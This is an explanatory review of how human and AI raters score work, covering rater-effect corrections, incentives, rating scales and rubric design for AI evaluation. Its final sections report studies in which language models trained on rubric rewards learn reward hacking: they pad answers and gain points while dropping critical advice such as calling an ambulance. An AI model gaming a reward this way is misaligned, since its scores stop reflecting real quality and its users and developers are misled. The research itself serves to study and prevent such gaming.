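In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) tried the model on public data from OpenAI. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, which were mostly language models with different training but also included human writers and a method that copied an article's first three sentences. Most raters rarely used the low scores and often gave a 7, especially for accuracy and coherence.

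Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. The researchers also estimated separate thresholds for each rater, which reveal central tendency. A rater who avoids 1 and 7 gives them only to extremely bad or extremely good work, so that rater's thresholds lie far apart. One of the severe raters showed this pattern for many of the sources.

In the uncorrected averages, T5 scored highest among the language models. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that uncorrected scores misrepresent how the models compare, because some models had lenient raters and others had harsh ones.

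The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a severe rater lowered all 19 alike, and severity should largely have cancelled out when the averages were compared. The researchers also fitted the Rasch model separately to each source, because they couldn't estimate one model for all of them. Separate fits can have different zero points, in which case their quality estimates aren't comparable. The researchers had no independent measure of quality to show which ranking was right, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept. It is more convincing as a way to find raters who need retraining.

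### Adjusting predictions to each rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, leaves the ratings alone and adjusts a reward model's predictions to each rater. The method uses the formula

predicted score = slope × reward + offset

The offset is higher for generous raters. The slope is higher for raters who spread their scores widely and lower for those who crowd them together. Estimating both from a few ratings is risky, because someone who happened to see three excellent responses will look generous. PEBS therefore moves each estimate towards the average of all raters, a technique called shrinkage. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

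weight = variance between raters / (variance between raters + error variance of the estimate)

Suppose that raters' offsets have a variance of 100 and a single rating has an error variance of 600. If a rater's six ratings suggest an offset 20 points above average, that estimate has an error variance of 600 / 6 = 100. The weight is then 0.5, and PEBS uses an offset 10 points above average. With 54 ratings, the weight would be 0.9 and PEBS would use 18 points.

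Raj tested this on 1,394 people in PRISM, whose scores run up to 100. With one slope and offset for everybody, the typical error in predicting a person's scores was 25.52 points. PEBS reduced it by 8.58%, to 23.33. When Raj used each person's earlier ratings to predict the later ones, the error fell by 7.55%, so people's rating habits seem fairly stable over the period PRISM covers.

Most of the gain comes from knowing which raters tend to score high or low. Correcting only this offset reduced the error by 7.46%, and this gain appeared even when Raj scrambled the rewards so that they carried no information. Demographic data would be a poor substitute for a person's own ratings. Of six characteristics, only gender was reliably linked to the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variance.

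PEBS doesn't change which of two responses the reward model prefers, because adding an offset and multiplying by a positive slope can't change their order. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with and without the method. PEBS is useful when the size of a score matters, as it does in some kinds of training. Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs, then trained two language models on the relabeled pairs. Their accuracy on pairs from people outside the training data rose by 8.81 and 12.90 percentage points, though the lower figure comes from a single run.

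The method needs at least five ratings from a person, and with about three it did worse than treating everybody alike. It improved predictions for 71.9% of people and worsened them for 28.1%. Shrinkage is strongest for people with few ratings, so the method treats an unusual rater with little data much like everyone else. Raj recommends a separate check on raters from minority groups when their views matter to the decision.

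## Raters' goals, pay and accountability

Some of a rater's generosity is deliberate, though statistical corrections treat it as a habit. A supervisor may know that an employee's work was poor and still enter a 4, because a 2 would deny the employee a raise and make the next year unpleasant. In the 1990s, Murphy and Cleveland centred their account of appraisal on such motives. They saw little evidence that supervisors lacked the tools or knowledge to rate accurately, which designers of better forms and training had assumed.

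### What supervisors want from a rating

Murphy and Cleveland distinguish four kinds of goal. A supervisor with a task performance goal uses the rating to influence the employee's later work, for example by giving a struggling employee an encouraging score. Interpersonal goals concern the supervisor's relationship with the employee. Strategic goals concern the standing of the supervisor or the team, since a supervisor whose staff all score badly looks bad too. Internalised goals come from the supervisor's own beliefs about how to rate. Some supervisors, for example, take pride in being hard to please.

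*Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) summarises a 1987 account by Longenecker, Sims and Gioia of managers who sometimes raised ratings to reward subordinates they liked, encourage loyalty or promote their own agendas. These managers also marked down rebellious subordinates whose work was otherwise good.

Most of these goals push ratings up. A high score brings the employee more money, avoids a quarrel and makes the supervisor look good, while few employers reward accurate ratings or punish inflated ones. Breuer, Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Social Ties and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, compared supervisors' ratings at a call-centre company with more objective measures of the same employees' performance. In smaller teams, where supervisors and staff presumably know each other better, ratings were higher than those measures warranted.

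In research described by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2010), Wang, Wong and Kwong found that raters inflate some ratings and deflate others, depending on their goals and on how well the employee performs. The usual correction for severity subtracts the same number from all of a rater's ratings, so it can't undo a distortion that changes direction from one employee to the next.

### Ratings for research and ratings for pay

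If supervisors inflate their ratings on purpose, they should rate more strictly when nothing depends on the result. Taylor and Wherry predicted this in 1951, but only about half of the later studies found it. Jawahar and Williams combined 22 experiments that varied the purpose of the ratings, with a total sample of 57,775. Ratings for pay, promotion and similar decisions averaged a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research or staff development. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average rating in the first group would be higher than about 63% of the ratings in the second.

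The gap between ratings made for decisions and ratings made for research was larger among practising managers rating real subordinates than among students in laboratories. This fits Murphy and Cleveland's explanation, because the students had no working relationship to protect.

It is less clear that inflated ratings are also less informative. Jawahar and Williams cite a review in which job interviews predicted research ratings better than administrative ones (correlations of .47 and .36). A review of two ability tests found the opposite (.57 for research ratings and .83 for administrative ones), though the administrative group had only 581 people. Speer and colleagues found that supervisors agree with each other only slightly less when the ratings count.

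### A trade-off between accuracy and kindness

Economists often describe the supervisor's choice with a model that Prendergast and Topel published in 1996. The supervisor first forms a best estimate of the employee's performance, which lies somewhere between what they observed and what is normal for the job. The less they have observed, the closer the estimate stays to normal. Then they weigh two concerns. They care about the employee, who gains from a higher rating, and they care about accuracy, because the employer penalises errors. In the version that Kusterer and Sliwka (2024), in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, tested, raters may also value accuracy for its own sake, and the result is

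rating = best estimate + (concern for the employee × employee's gain per point) / concern for accuracy

Kusterer and Sliwka recruited 780 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to type out text from hard-to-read images. Each worker got ten pages of ten images. Other people on the site then acted as supervisors. Each saw one worker's score on either one page or four, along with the average and spread for all workers, and then rated that worker's percentage of correct answers. In some groups, the worker earned 2 cents more for each rating point. In some groups, the supervisor earned a reward for accuracy, equal to $4 minus 0.04 cents times the square of the error.

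Suppose a supervisor who is paid for accuracy thinks a worker deserves a rating of 45, and values a dollar for the worker as much as 20 cents for themselves. Adding 5 points gives the worker 10 cents, which is worth 2 cents to the supervisor, and lowers the supervisor's expected accuracy pay by 1 cent. Adding 10 points is worth 4 cents to the supervisor but lowers that pay by 4 cents, so the supervisor does best by giving a 50. Without accuracy pay, only conscience would keep the supervisor from rating the worker higher.

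The true average was about 42.5 in every group. The last two columns show how much of the variance in workers' true performance the ratings could predict.

| Group | Average rating, flat pay for supervisor | Average rating, accuracy pay | Variance predicted, flat pay | Variance predicted, accuracy pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worker bonus, one page seen | 43.2 | 42.6 | 18.0% | 12.0% |
| Worker bonus, one page seen | 51.5 | 46.7 | 7.5% | 13.4% |
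| Worker bonus, four pages seen | 50.4 | 45.5 | 16.8% | 26.4% |

Supervisors showed no appreciable leniency until the worker's bonus depended on their ratings. The bonus then raised ratings by 8.3 points, although supervisor and worker were anonymous to each other and would never meet. Paying supervisors for accuracy removed about two thirds of this increase. It did not significantly reduce errors when there was no bonus, and so no motive to distort. Seeing four pages instead of one helped about as much as paying for accuracy.

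Kusterer and Sliwka measured how generously each supervisor split money with a stranger. They expected the generous ones to inflate ratings most when a bonus was at stake, but found no sign of this. Generous supervisors spent more time on the rating, wrote longer explanations and made smaller errors. Concern for the person rated can therefore make a rater more careful as well as more lenient.

### Would abolishing ratings help?

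At a psychology conference in 2015, two teams debated whether employers should get rid of performance ratings, and they published their arguments the next year. Murphy, Alan Colquitt of the drug company Eli Lilly and Rob Ollander-Krane of the clothing company Gap argued for abolition. They pointed out that decades of work on scales and training had hardly improved ratings in real organisations, as one would expect if the problem were supervisors' motives. A manager's job is to get the best out of people, and an honest low rating may get in the way, so on this view a smart manager will do everything possible to subvert the system.

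Seymour Adler, Michael Campion and Amy Grubb replied that managers judge their staff whether or not they have to record a rating. Some companies that claimed to have dropped ratings still had managers recommend a raise or bonus, which is itself a rating. They also argued that written comments alone would be less reliable, and that nobody had shown that managers freed from ratings would talk to their staff more often or better. They accepted that managers' motivation mattered more than their skill, and proposed evaluating and rewarding managers for how well they manage their staff's performance.

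If supervisors inflate scores to protect people's pay, they have the same reason to inflate the raises they recommend, so the diagnosis supports the defenders on this point. Abolishing scores makes more sense for an employer who also stops tying individual pay to individual merit, but Murphy's side conceded that few employers are ready to do that.

Raters' motives also explain less than supporters of this diagnosis suggest. They account well for how high ratings are, but much less well for how inaccurate they are. In Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment, supervisors with flat pay and no bonus to protect had a typical error of about 23 points. Entering the average shown on the screen for every worker would have produced a typical error of about 15.5. These supervisors had little reason to distort their ratings, and although they had seen only a tenth of the work, they made poor use of what they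 saw. Supervisors in real organisations also disagree a good deal when they rate only for research.

### Motives among people who rate AI responses

In Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment, the groups without a worker bonus most closely match AI rating, because contractors have little reason to be kind to a chatbot. Ratings in those groups were noisy but not inflated. Some supervisors in the experiment were diligent for the worker's sake. Contractors may not show that diligence unless they care about the people who will use the model.

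Contractors have their own interests instead. Most of the evidence on these interests concerns the conditions that create them, and their effect on preference data is largely inferred.

Pay by the task rewards speed. A rater who earns $1 per comparison makes $15 an hour by spending four minutes on each and $30 by spending two. Hourly pay removes this incentive, though a quota can bring it back. Timing raters is a weak check on their care. Kusterer and Sliwka found a correlation of only −.10 between the time a supervisor took and the squared error of the rating. The correlation was slightly stronger for the length of the written explanation, at −.17, but raters who know that length counts can easily pad their explanations.

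Raters also have reason to fear having their work rejected. On Mechanical Turk, the people who commission tasks can shut out workers with too many rejections. Kusterer and Sliwka admitted only people who had completed at least 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 98%, so someone with 1,000 tasks can have had at most 20 rejections. Such workers have a strong interest in giving answers that nobody will question, which in a comparison of two chatbot responses means choosing the one that most people would pick at first sight.

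Where contractors review each other's work, as on some of the OpenAI projects that Cox described, a rater can also try to guess what the reviewer likes. If a reviewer often sends back ratings that favor the shorter answer, raters will soon choose it less often. The preference data will then record that reviewer's taste as if it were the judgment of many raters.

Finally, a rater can hand the work to a chatbot. Cox reported that contractors lost their jobs for this, so it does happen, but the report doesn't show how often. The other pressures all make it more attractive, because a chatbot is fast and tends to give a defensible answer with a fluent justification. If many raters consult the same chatbot, their choices will also agree more, and quality will appear to improve to a developer who measures it by agreement.

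Reports on raters' working conditions suggest that many would find it hard to resist these pressures. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk gather public accounts of low pay, insecure contracts, high daily workloads and scant mental health support, and of vendors that charge AI companies far more than they pay the workers. Most of the evidence on psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where people read violent or abusive material. Much less public information is available about raters who compare ordinary responses.

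### Strain as a possible source of bias

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters' mood and strain affect which responses they prefer. They hypothesise that people under sustained strain come to favour responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation and leave practical advice for later. Strain could carry over from safety labelling to other rating work, or arise when raters compare responses to prompts about self-harm, abuse or violence.

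Strain might not average out across raters as ordinary bad moods mostly would, because people who work for the same vendor share schedules, rules and material. If a fifth of the choices came from strained raters, and strain made them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the sympathetic response, that response would be chosen 3 points more often overall, however many raters there were.

Shared conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. For groups of n raters whose answers correlate at ρ within the group, the number of raters is worth only

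effective number = number of raters / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With groups of 200 and a within-group correlation of .1, a thousand raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The .1 is only an illustration, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among people who supply preference data.

They set out five predictions:

- A rater's preference for validating responses grows with the amount of distressing material the rater has read.
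- Models that have absorbed the bias show it most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
- Models trained with different groups of raters, under different conditions, differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models spend more of a reply on validation, relative to redirecting the user, when the user is in distress.
- On prompts that fall between a safety refusal and emotional support, affected models lean towards support.

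Only the prediction about exposure concerns raters, and testing it requires records that AI companies keep private. The other three concern finished models, and a company may have made its model warm on purpose. Even clear results on all four would be weak evidence about the raters. The hypothesis would be less plausible if raters' choices stayed stable over a session and over months, after researchers accounted for changes in topic, model and instructions.

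A developer could run a stronger test than any of these by randomly assigning raters to a distressing or a neutral batch of prompts, then giving everyone the same pairs to compare. A difference between the two groups' choices would show that exposure had changed them. Until someone reports such a result, strain is only a possible explanation for overly sympathetic chatbots, though it is still a good reason to improve working conditions.

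### Pay for accuracy

In Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment, paying supervisors for accuracy worked when they had a motive to distort their ratings. Contractors more often want to save time, and a reward for accuracy could offset that motive. When workers received no bonus, supervisors paid for accuracy spent about 15 seconds longer on a rating that otherwise took a minute and a half, but the difference was marginally significant and errors did not reliably fall.

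The accuracy pay may have been too small, since an error of 10 points cost a supervisor only 4 cents. The formula also paid people who made no effort. A supervisor who gave every worker the average score would have lost about 10 cents to errors, while the supervisors with accuracy pay and no worker bonus lost about 18 cents on average. A developer who pays raters by how close their scores come to the truth can expect some of them to learn to score everything near the average, a pattern called central tendency.

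The greater obstacle is that nobody knows the true score for most chatbot responses, whereas the experiment's software had each worker's true score. Developers can pay raters for accuracy on gold questions, whose answers they know, but they can compare other ratings only with other people's opinions.

### Why pay for agreement rewards conformity

The obvious substitute is to pay raters for agreeing with each other. *Multi-Rater Performance Evaluations and Incentives* (Ockenfels, Sliwka and Werner, 2024) used such a rule in a laboratory. Three supervisors each received a different, imprecise signal of how many counting problems an employee had solved. They discussed it by chat for 150 seconds and then entered their ratings separately. If all three ratings matched, each supervisor earned more the closer the rating was to the true number. If any two differed, nobody earned anything for that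 round.

The groups were more accurate than supervisors who worked alone with one signal. But a single supervisor who saw all three signals was about as accurate as the groups, so the gain came from the extra information. The supervisors also had no reason to settle on a convenient number, since a wrong answer cost them money even when everyone agreed.

That safeguard is gone when there is no known answer. Suppose raters earn 10 cents whenever they choose the same response as a randomly selected colleague. Response A is long and confident but contains an invented statistic, and response B is correct. Finding the error takes five minutes, and three in ten raters look for it. A rater who skims and picks A has a 70% chance of a match and earns an average of 7 cents, while one who finds the error and picks B has a 30% chance and earns an average of 3 cents for more work.

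Raters who notice this will stop checking, which makes a choice of B even less likely to match. In the end everyone picks A and agreement is perfect, but the choices don't measure quality. Raters only have to predict what others will choose for this to happen, so it can happen even if none of them is dishonest by nature. Choices based on superficial features such as length are easier to predict than choices based on a careful check.

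Paying raters for agreement does the most harm on contested questions and items with hidden errors, where a developer most needs independent judgement. It does less harm when most raters will get the item right, as with a simple sum. Dismissing raters who often disagree with the majority creates the same incentive to agree, with a larger penalty. Fleisig and colleagues found that such filters remove honest dissenters, and the raters who remain may learn to stop dissenting.

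### Answering to a reviewer

Another remedy is to make raters justify their ratings to someone. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993) summarises earlier work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock on why this can help or backfire. People who know the opinion of the person they must answer to shift their judgement towards it, while those who don't know it think more carefully and in more complex ways. Whether a review improves a particular set of ratings will depend on who does the reviewing and what the rater knows about them. *The effect of rater accountability on performance ratings* (Harari and Rudolph, 2017) is a meta-analysis of research on this remedy.

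Many employers use a group version of the remedy, in which managers meet to compare and adjust the ratings they propose. In a 2011 survey that Ockenfels and colleagues cite, 54% of large US companies with a formal appraisal process held such meetings. The field studies they cite give mixed results. Grabner and colleagues found that the meetings discipline supervisors who give biased ratings. Demeré and colleagues found that ratings were less lenient but more crowded together. In a study by Bol and colleagues, ratings moved closer to the distribution the firm wanted, but some supervisors behaved strategically. A closer match to that distribution also doesn't show whether the right employees' ratings changed.

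Tetlock's findings suggest concealing the reviewer's opinion from AI raters until they have committed to a choice and given reasons. The reviewer should also judge the two answers before seeing the rater's choice, or the reviewer will feel pressure to agree with the rater. Raters will still know the developer's written guidelines and should follow them, because the developer wants raters to apply its standard for a good answer, but not to copy a reviewer's reading of a particular case.

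### Separate channels for separate purposes

In 1965 Meyer, Kay and French argued that employers should not use one appraisal both to set pay and to give feedback. Supervisors tend to withhold a frank comment when they know it will cost someone money. Consistent with this, Kusterer and Sliwka found that tying ratings to a bonus made the ratings less useful for deciding whom to promote.

AI developers face a similar conflict when they use raters' choices both to train a model and to decide which raters to keep. They could assess raters on a separate set of items and promise that disagreement on the rest will not affect anyone's pay. Raters also need a way to report distressing material or bad guidelines without going through the person who approves their work, and an "I can't tell" button they can use without penalty.

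The separation works only if raters believe in it. When a developer hides test items among ordinary ones, a cautious rater will treat every item as a test and give the safe answer. Announcing the tests avoids this, but then raters may take care only during the tests. Using tests with expert-checked answers partly solves the problem, because a rater who thinks any item could be a test does best by looking for the right answer, provided that the experts' answers are right and the pay covers the time needed to find them.

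## Rating scales and rubrics

Even a rater with the time and motivation to judge carefully needs to know what a 4 for accuracy means. Designers of appraisal forms have tried for decades to define each rating on the form itself, and AI developers are now trying to do the same with rubrics.

### Four kinds of scale and the errors they target

On a graphic scale, a supervisor might rate "communication skills" from poor (1) to excellent (5). These labels don't specify what good communication is. The textbook chapter *Performance Appraisal Part 1* notes that it may mean one thing for a salesperson and another for a software developer. Supervisors apply their own standards, so one supervisor's 4 may be another's 3.

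Smith and Kendall's behaviourally anchored rating scales were meant to give everyone the same standard. Designers build one in five steps:

1. **Collect critical incidents.** People who know the job describe occasions when someone did it especially well or badly. For one study of military officers, researchers gathered more than 3,000 descriptions.
2. **Sort them into dimensions.** The designers group similar incidents and write a definition for each group, such as courtesy or accuracy.
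3. **Have a second group re-sort them.** Other experts get the definitions and the unsorted incidents. An incident survives only if enough of them, often 50% to 75%, put it back where it came from.
4. **Scale the survivors.** Experts rate how good or bad each behaviour is, usually on five to nine points.
5. **Choose the anchors.** The designers keep behaviours whose ratings vary little (a standard deviation below 1.5, for example) and place them along the scale.

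The re-sorting shows which dimensions are unclear. Suppose a call-centre agent promised a refund in two days when refunds take ten. If 11 of 20 experts file this example under accuracy and nine under courtesy, a rule requiring 70% agreement removes it, because supervisors would probably be just as divided.

Blanz and Ghiselli's mixed standard scale is meant to reduce leniency and halo by hiding the order of the examples. A generous supervisor can't just tick 5 for everything, because the form doesn't list ratings from best to worst. The scale can also reveal some careless raters, since an agent can't be both better than the good example and worse than the poor one.

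Forced-choice scales hide even more from the supervisor, who picks whichever of three or four equally flattering statements best describes the employee. Someone else calculates the score from values the supervisor doesn't see. If "stays calm with angry callers" and "keeps a tidy desk" sound equally nice but only the first distinguishes strong agents, a supervisor who wants to help a weak agent won't know which to choose.

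### The moratorium and its end

Landy later recalled that his 1980 review with Jim Farr covered hundreds of articles from the previous 30 years. According to *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating*, the two found no clear evidence that any format was better than the others and called for a moratorium on format research.

Other reviews agreed. The National Research Council reported in 1991 that the type of scale has very little effect on rating quality, as long as the dimensions and anchors are clear. Using more than five points brings little or no gain, and reliability drops with fewer than three or more than nine.

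Some studies comparing rating formats used Smith and Kendall's procedure to develop the dimensions for every scale, so even the plain scales benefited from careful analysis of the job. These studies can only show whether printing examples on the form adds any further benefit. The evidence on formats is therefore no reason to skip defining the dimensions.

A more serious objection is that researchers mostly judged a format by whether it reduced halo or leniency, and neither is a good guide to accuracy. If a form made ratings more accurate without changing either measure, researchers would have counted it as a failure. Landy lifted the moratorium in 2009.

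### Scales with a built-in frame of reference

Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, tested a simpler design that avoids two complaints about anchored scales. Supervisors sometimes treat an anchor as the exact behaviour they must have seen, or find that two anchors fit the same employee. Their frame-of-reference scales define each dimension and give examples of effective and ineffective behaviour, but don't tie the examples to particular scores.

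Bosses and subordinates used the old form to rate 131 managers on an executive degree course, and the new form to rate 190 managers in later years. The share of variance reflecting differences between dimensions rose from 19% to 31%, the share due to error fell from 50% to 40%, and the average correlation between dimensions fell from .58 to .40. However, these were different managers, and the designers had also revised other parts of the form. These results also don't show that the ratings became more accurate, because nobody knew how good the managers really were.

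For that reason the researchers also ran an experiment with 151 students, who watched two recorded meetings and rated the manager in each. Experts had already agreed on scores for both. One group used a form with examples, another had frame-of-reference training (practice ratings with feedback) and used a form without examples, and a control group had neither examples nor training. The examples and the training improved accuracy by about the same amount overall. Training did better on one of the five measures, the error in the overall level of the scores. That error was 0.56 after training, 0.63 with the examples and 0.71 in the control group.

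Hoffman and colleagues describe the gains as generally small to moderate and recommend full training where an employer can afford it. The students had no reason to distort their ratings, so the experiment didn't test whether examples on a form would restrain a supervisor from distorting ratings to protect someone's pay.

### Anchors for factual accuracy

A developer could use the same approach to write anchors for AI responses. Suppose raters will score factual accuracy from 1 to 3. The developer tries out the anchors on a question about who the first woman to win a Nobel Prize was and what she won it for. The answer is Marie Curie, who shared the 1903 physics prize for research on radiation.

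| Score | Anchor | Sample response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The answer to the question is correct, and so is everything else | "Marie Curie, who shared the 1903 physics prize for research on radiation." |
| 2 | The answer to the question is correct, but a side detail is wrong | "Marie Curie, who shared the 1903 physics prize for research on radiation. She won the chemistry prize in 1921." (It was 1911.) |
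| 1 | Any part of the answer to the question is wrong | "Irène Joliot-Curie, who shared the 1935 chemistry prize for making new radioactive elements." |

Trying the anchors on real responses shows where the wording fails. If the top anchor said only "every statement is correct", the third response might earn a 3, because everything it says about Joliot-Curie is true, even though she wasn't the first woman to win. Another response might correctly name Marie Curie but wrongly say she won the 1903 prize for discovering radium. Raters could reasonably give it a 2 or a 1 unless the lowest anchor covers "any part" of the answer.

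The reply "Marie Curie" on its own deserves a 3 for accuracy. It leaves out half of what the user asked, but that fault belongs under completeness. A second group could check whether the criteria are distinct by sorting sample faults into them, as in Smith and Kendall's third step. If the group keeps putting the same fault under different criteria, the definitions overlap.

### Rubrics for AI responses

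AI developers use rubrics in three ways. They give them to human raters as instructions, like the guide for OpenAI's contractors that Cox obtained. They use them to test models. They also turn rubrics into training rewards by having an AI judge check each response against the criteria.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a prominent test called HealthBench, which has 5,000 medical conversations. Physicians wrote the rubrics, which are specific to each conversation and cover matters such as factuality, safety and communication. When a rubric serves as a reward, the usual formula is

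reward = points for the criteria that the response meets / total points available

A criterion can also carry negative points, for something the response should avoid.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed rules for writing a rubric. Each rubric has two to ten yes-or-no questions, and each question covers one requirement. Two people independently write a rubric from the user's request, and a senior reviewer merges the two versions. The writers don't see any responses, so they can't tailor the criteria to one they like. Smith and Kendall's designers instead started with examples of good and bad work, which is more likely to catch faults that nobody would think of in advance.

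### Whether rubrics raise agreement

Written definitions seem to help raters agree somewhat more. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), eight AI models placed political actors on scales between two opposing positions. Two models disagreed by an average of 2.43 points when they saw only the names of the positions, and by 2.12 when they also saw written definitions. Some of this 13% reduction could come from the definitions pushing every model in the same direction.

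Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared three formats that developers often have to choose between:

| Format | What the rater records | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic score | One overall number | Nobody can see how the rater weighed the different qualities |
| Separate criteria | A number for each quality | Halo can link the scores, and someone must decide how to combine them |
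| Yes-or-no checklist | Whether the response meets each requirement | A trivial slip and a dangerous error can both count as one "no" |

The study had two AI models from 2024 rate student essays and model responses that people had already rated. It measured how similarly the humans and AI ordered the items using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when it matches no better than chance.

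Splitting up the judgement did not reliably help. On one essay topic, GPT-4o agreed with people more closely on four of five separate criteria than on the overall score. On two other topics, agreement was lower on every separate criterion. For responses that had to follow instructions, τ was .54 for holistic scores and .46 for checklist answers. (The comparison may be unfair to checklists, since yes-or-no answers produce many ties.)

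How the AI model received the checklist mattered more. When it answered all the questions at once, τ fell to .17 because it tended to say yes to everything. Answering each question separately largely prevented this, much as separate ratings are supposed to reduce halo in people. On the essays, GPT-4o's agreement with people always rose when it judged one criterion at a time and saw examples of high-, middling- and low-scoring essays. For word choice on one topic, τ rose from .44 to .55.

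A checklist total and an overall impression can also measure different things. The same experts scored the responses as a whole and answered the checklist questions, but the correlation (τ) between their overall scores and their share of "yes" answers was only about .5. A developer who replaces overall scores with a checklist may therefore get a different ranking.

None of this shows whether a rubric makes human raters agree more with one another, or whether it makes anyone's ratings more accurate.

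### Whether rubrics make judgements more accurate

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences. They chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. AI judges tried to pick the better response using no rubric, a rubric they wrote themselves, or one that people had written.

| AI judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
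|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Because the researchers selected pairs that mislead judges, two of these judges did worse than chance when they had no rubric. The gains from rubrics would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. But the selection can't explain why the judges did so much better with human-written rubrics than with their own on the same pairs.

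AI models can write better rubrics when they have human judgements to learn from. In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025), a program started with a one-line instruction to rate essays from 1 to 6, revised it repeatedly, and kept the version that best matched human scores. That version could match the scores more closely than a rubric carefully written by humans. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a rubric generator trained on experts' choices between research reports. It predicted 65.7% of the choices, while two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Both methods used human judgements as the standard, so any bias the raters shared could end up in the rubric.

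A judge may also fail to apply a good rubric. One AI judge in Zhang and colleagues' study noted that a response lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose it anyway for its better explanation.

### How detail draws attention to trivial criteria

Adding criteria doesn't always improve a rubric. The National Research Council warned that in managers' appraisals, a comprehensive list of tasks "may focus raters' attention on trivial criteria". A list of tasks doesn't show which ones matter, and the easiest to observe aren't always the most important. The council cites a study of infantrymen who spent less than half their working time on the technical tasks they had trained for, so a form that listed only those tasks would have missed most of what they did.

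Machine-written rubrics for AI responses have a similar fault. Zhang and colleagues tested five programs that write such rubrics. Three of the programs averaged 13 to 15 criteria per request. Between 54% and 76% of the programs' criteria matched nothing in the human-written rubric, and their rubrics included only 26% to 54% of the criteria that people considered essential. An unmatched criterion may still be useful, but in a separate analysis, 17.9% of machine-written criteria got the lowest rating for how much the request required them, compared with 10.1% of human-written ones.

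In one case, a user asked for code that would convert every possible SQL query into another format. This isn't realistic, and the human-written rubric required the response to acknowledge that. The machine-written rubric required particular software libraries and a particular programming style. It led the judge to accept a response that falsely claimed to cover every case and to reject one that explained the limits.

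Long lists of criteria also leave raters less time for each one. With three minutes per response, a rater can spend 45 seconds on each of four criteria but only 12 seconds on each of 15. Checking whether a response has a heading takes two seconds, while checking a medical claim may take ten minutes, so raters are most likely to guess on the hard criteria. If all 15 criteria carry equal weight, the medical claim affects the score no more than the heading does.

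More criteria help when each one matters. One AI judge was 75.4% accurate with two criteria from the human rubric and 85.3% accurate with eight. Giving it more machine-written rubrics made almost no difference.

### How models game a rubric

Scoring errors matter more when the rubric becomes a training reward, because the model learns whatever raises the score. Developers call it reward hacking when the score goes up without the improvement it should represent. This can happen because the judge misapplies the rubric's criteria or because the criteria leave something out.

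Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two causes. They trained small language models on medical and scientific questions, using an AI judge to check answers against a rubric, and had three stronger judges from different companies check the same answers. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria the training judge had newly begun to credit. With a weak training judge, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of the new medical credits early on and 65% by the end. With a better training judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both training judges made the same kinds of error. They gave credit for half of a two-part requirement, for something the answer only implied, or for a statement on the right topic that didn't make the required point.

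Better judging did not solve the second problem. The three strong judges preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

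The content of the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The researchers did not test whether changing the balance of the criteria would help, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

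*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) puts much of the blame on adding up the points. Suppose a rubric for a question about sudden chest pain gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 2 points for each of five other items (warning signs, rest, diet, exercise and smoking). An answer that includes the ambulance, warning signs and rest earns 9 of 15 points. One that omits only the ambulance earns 10, so it ranks higher.

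The researchers found this pattern in a small medical model. They scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. One set was specific to each conversation, and the other covered points on which physicians had agreed more generally, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised the model's score on the conversation-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on the general criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

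The incentive was already visible when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it added 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

The damage varied by subject. AI judges that saw no rubric nearly always preferred the trained model in creative writing and usually did in dialogue. Adding up points seems most dangerous where one decision matters more than the rest of the answer, as in medical emergencies.

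### Repairing the reward

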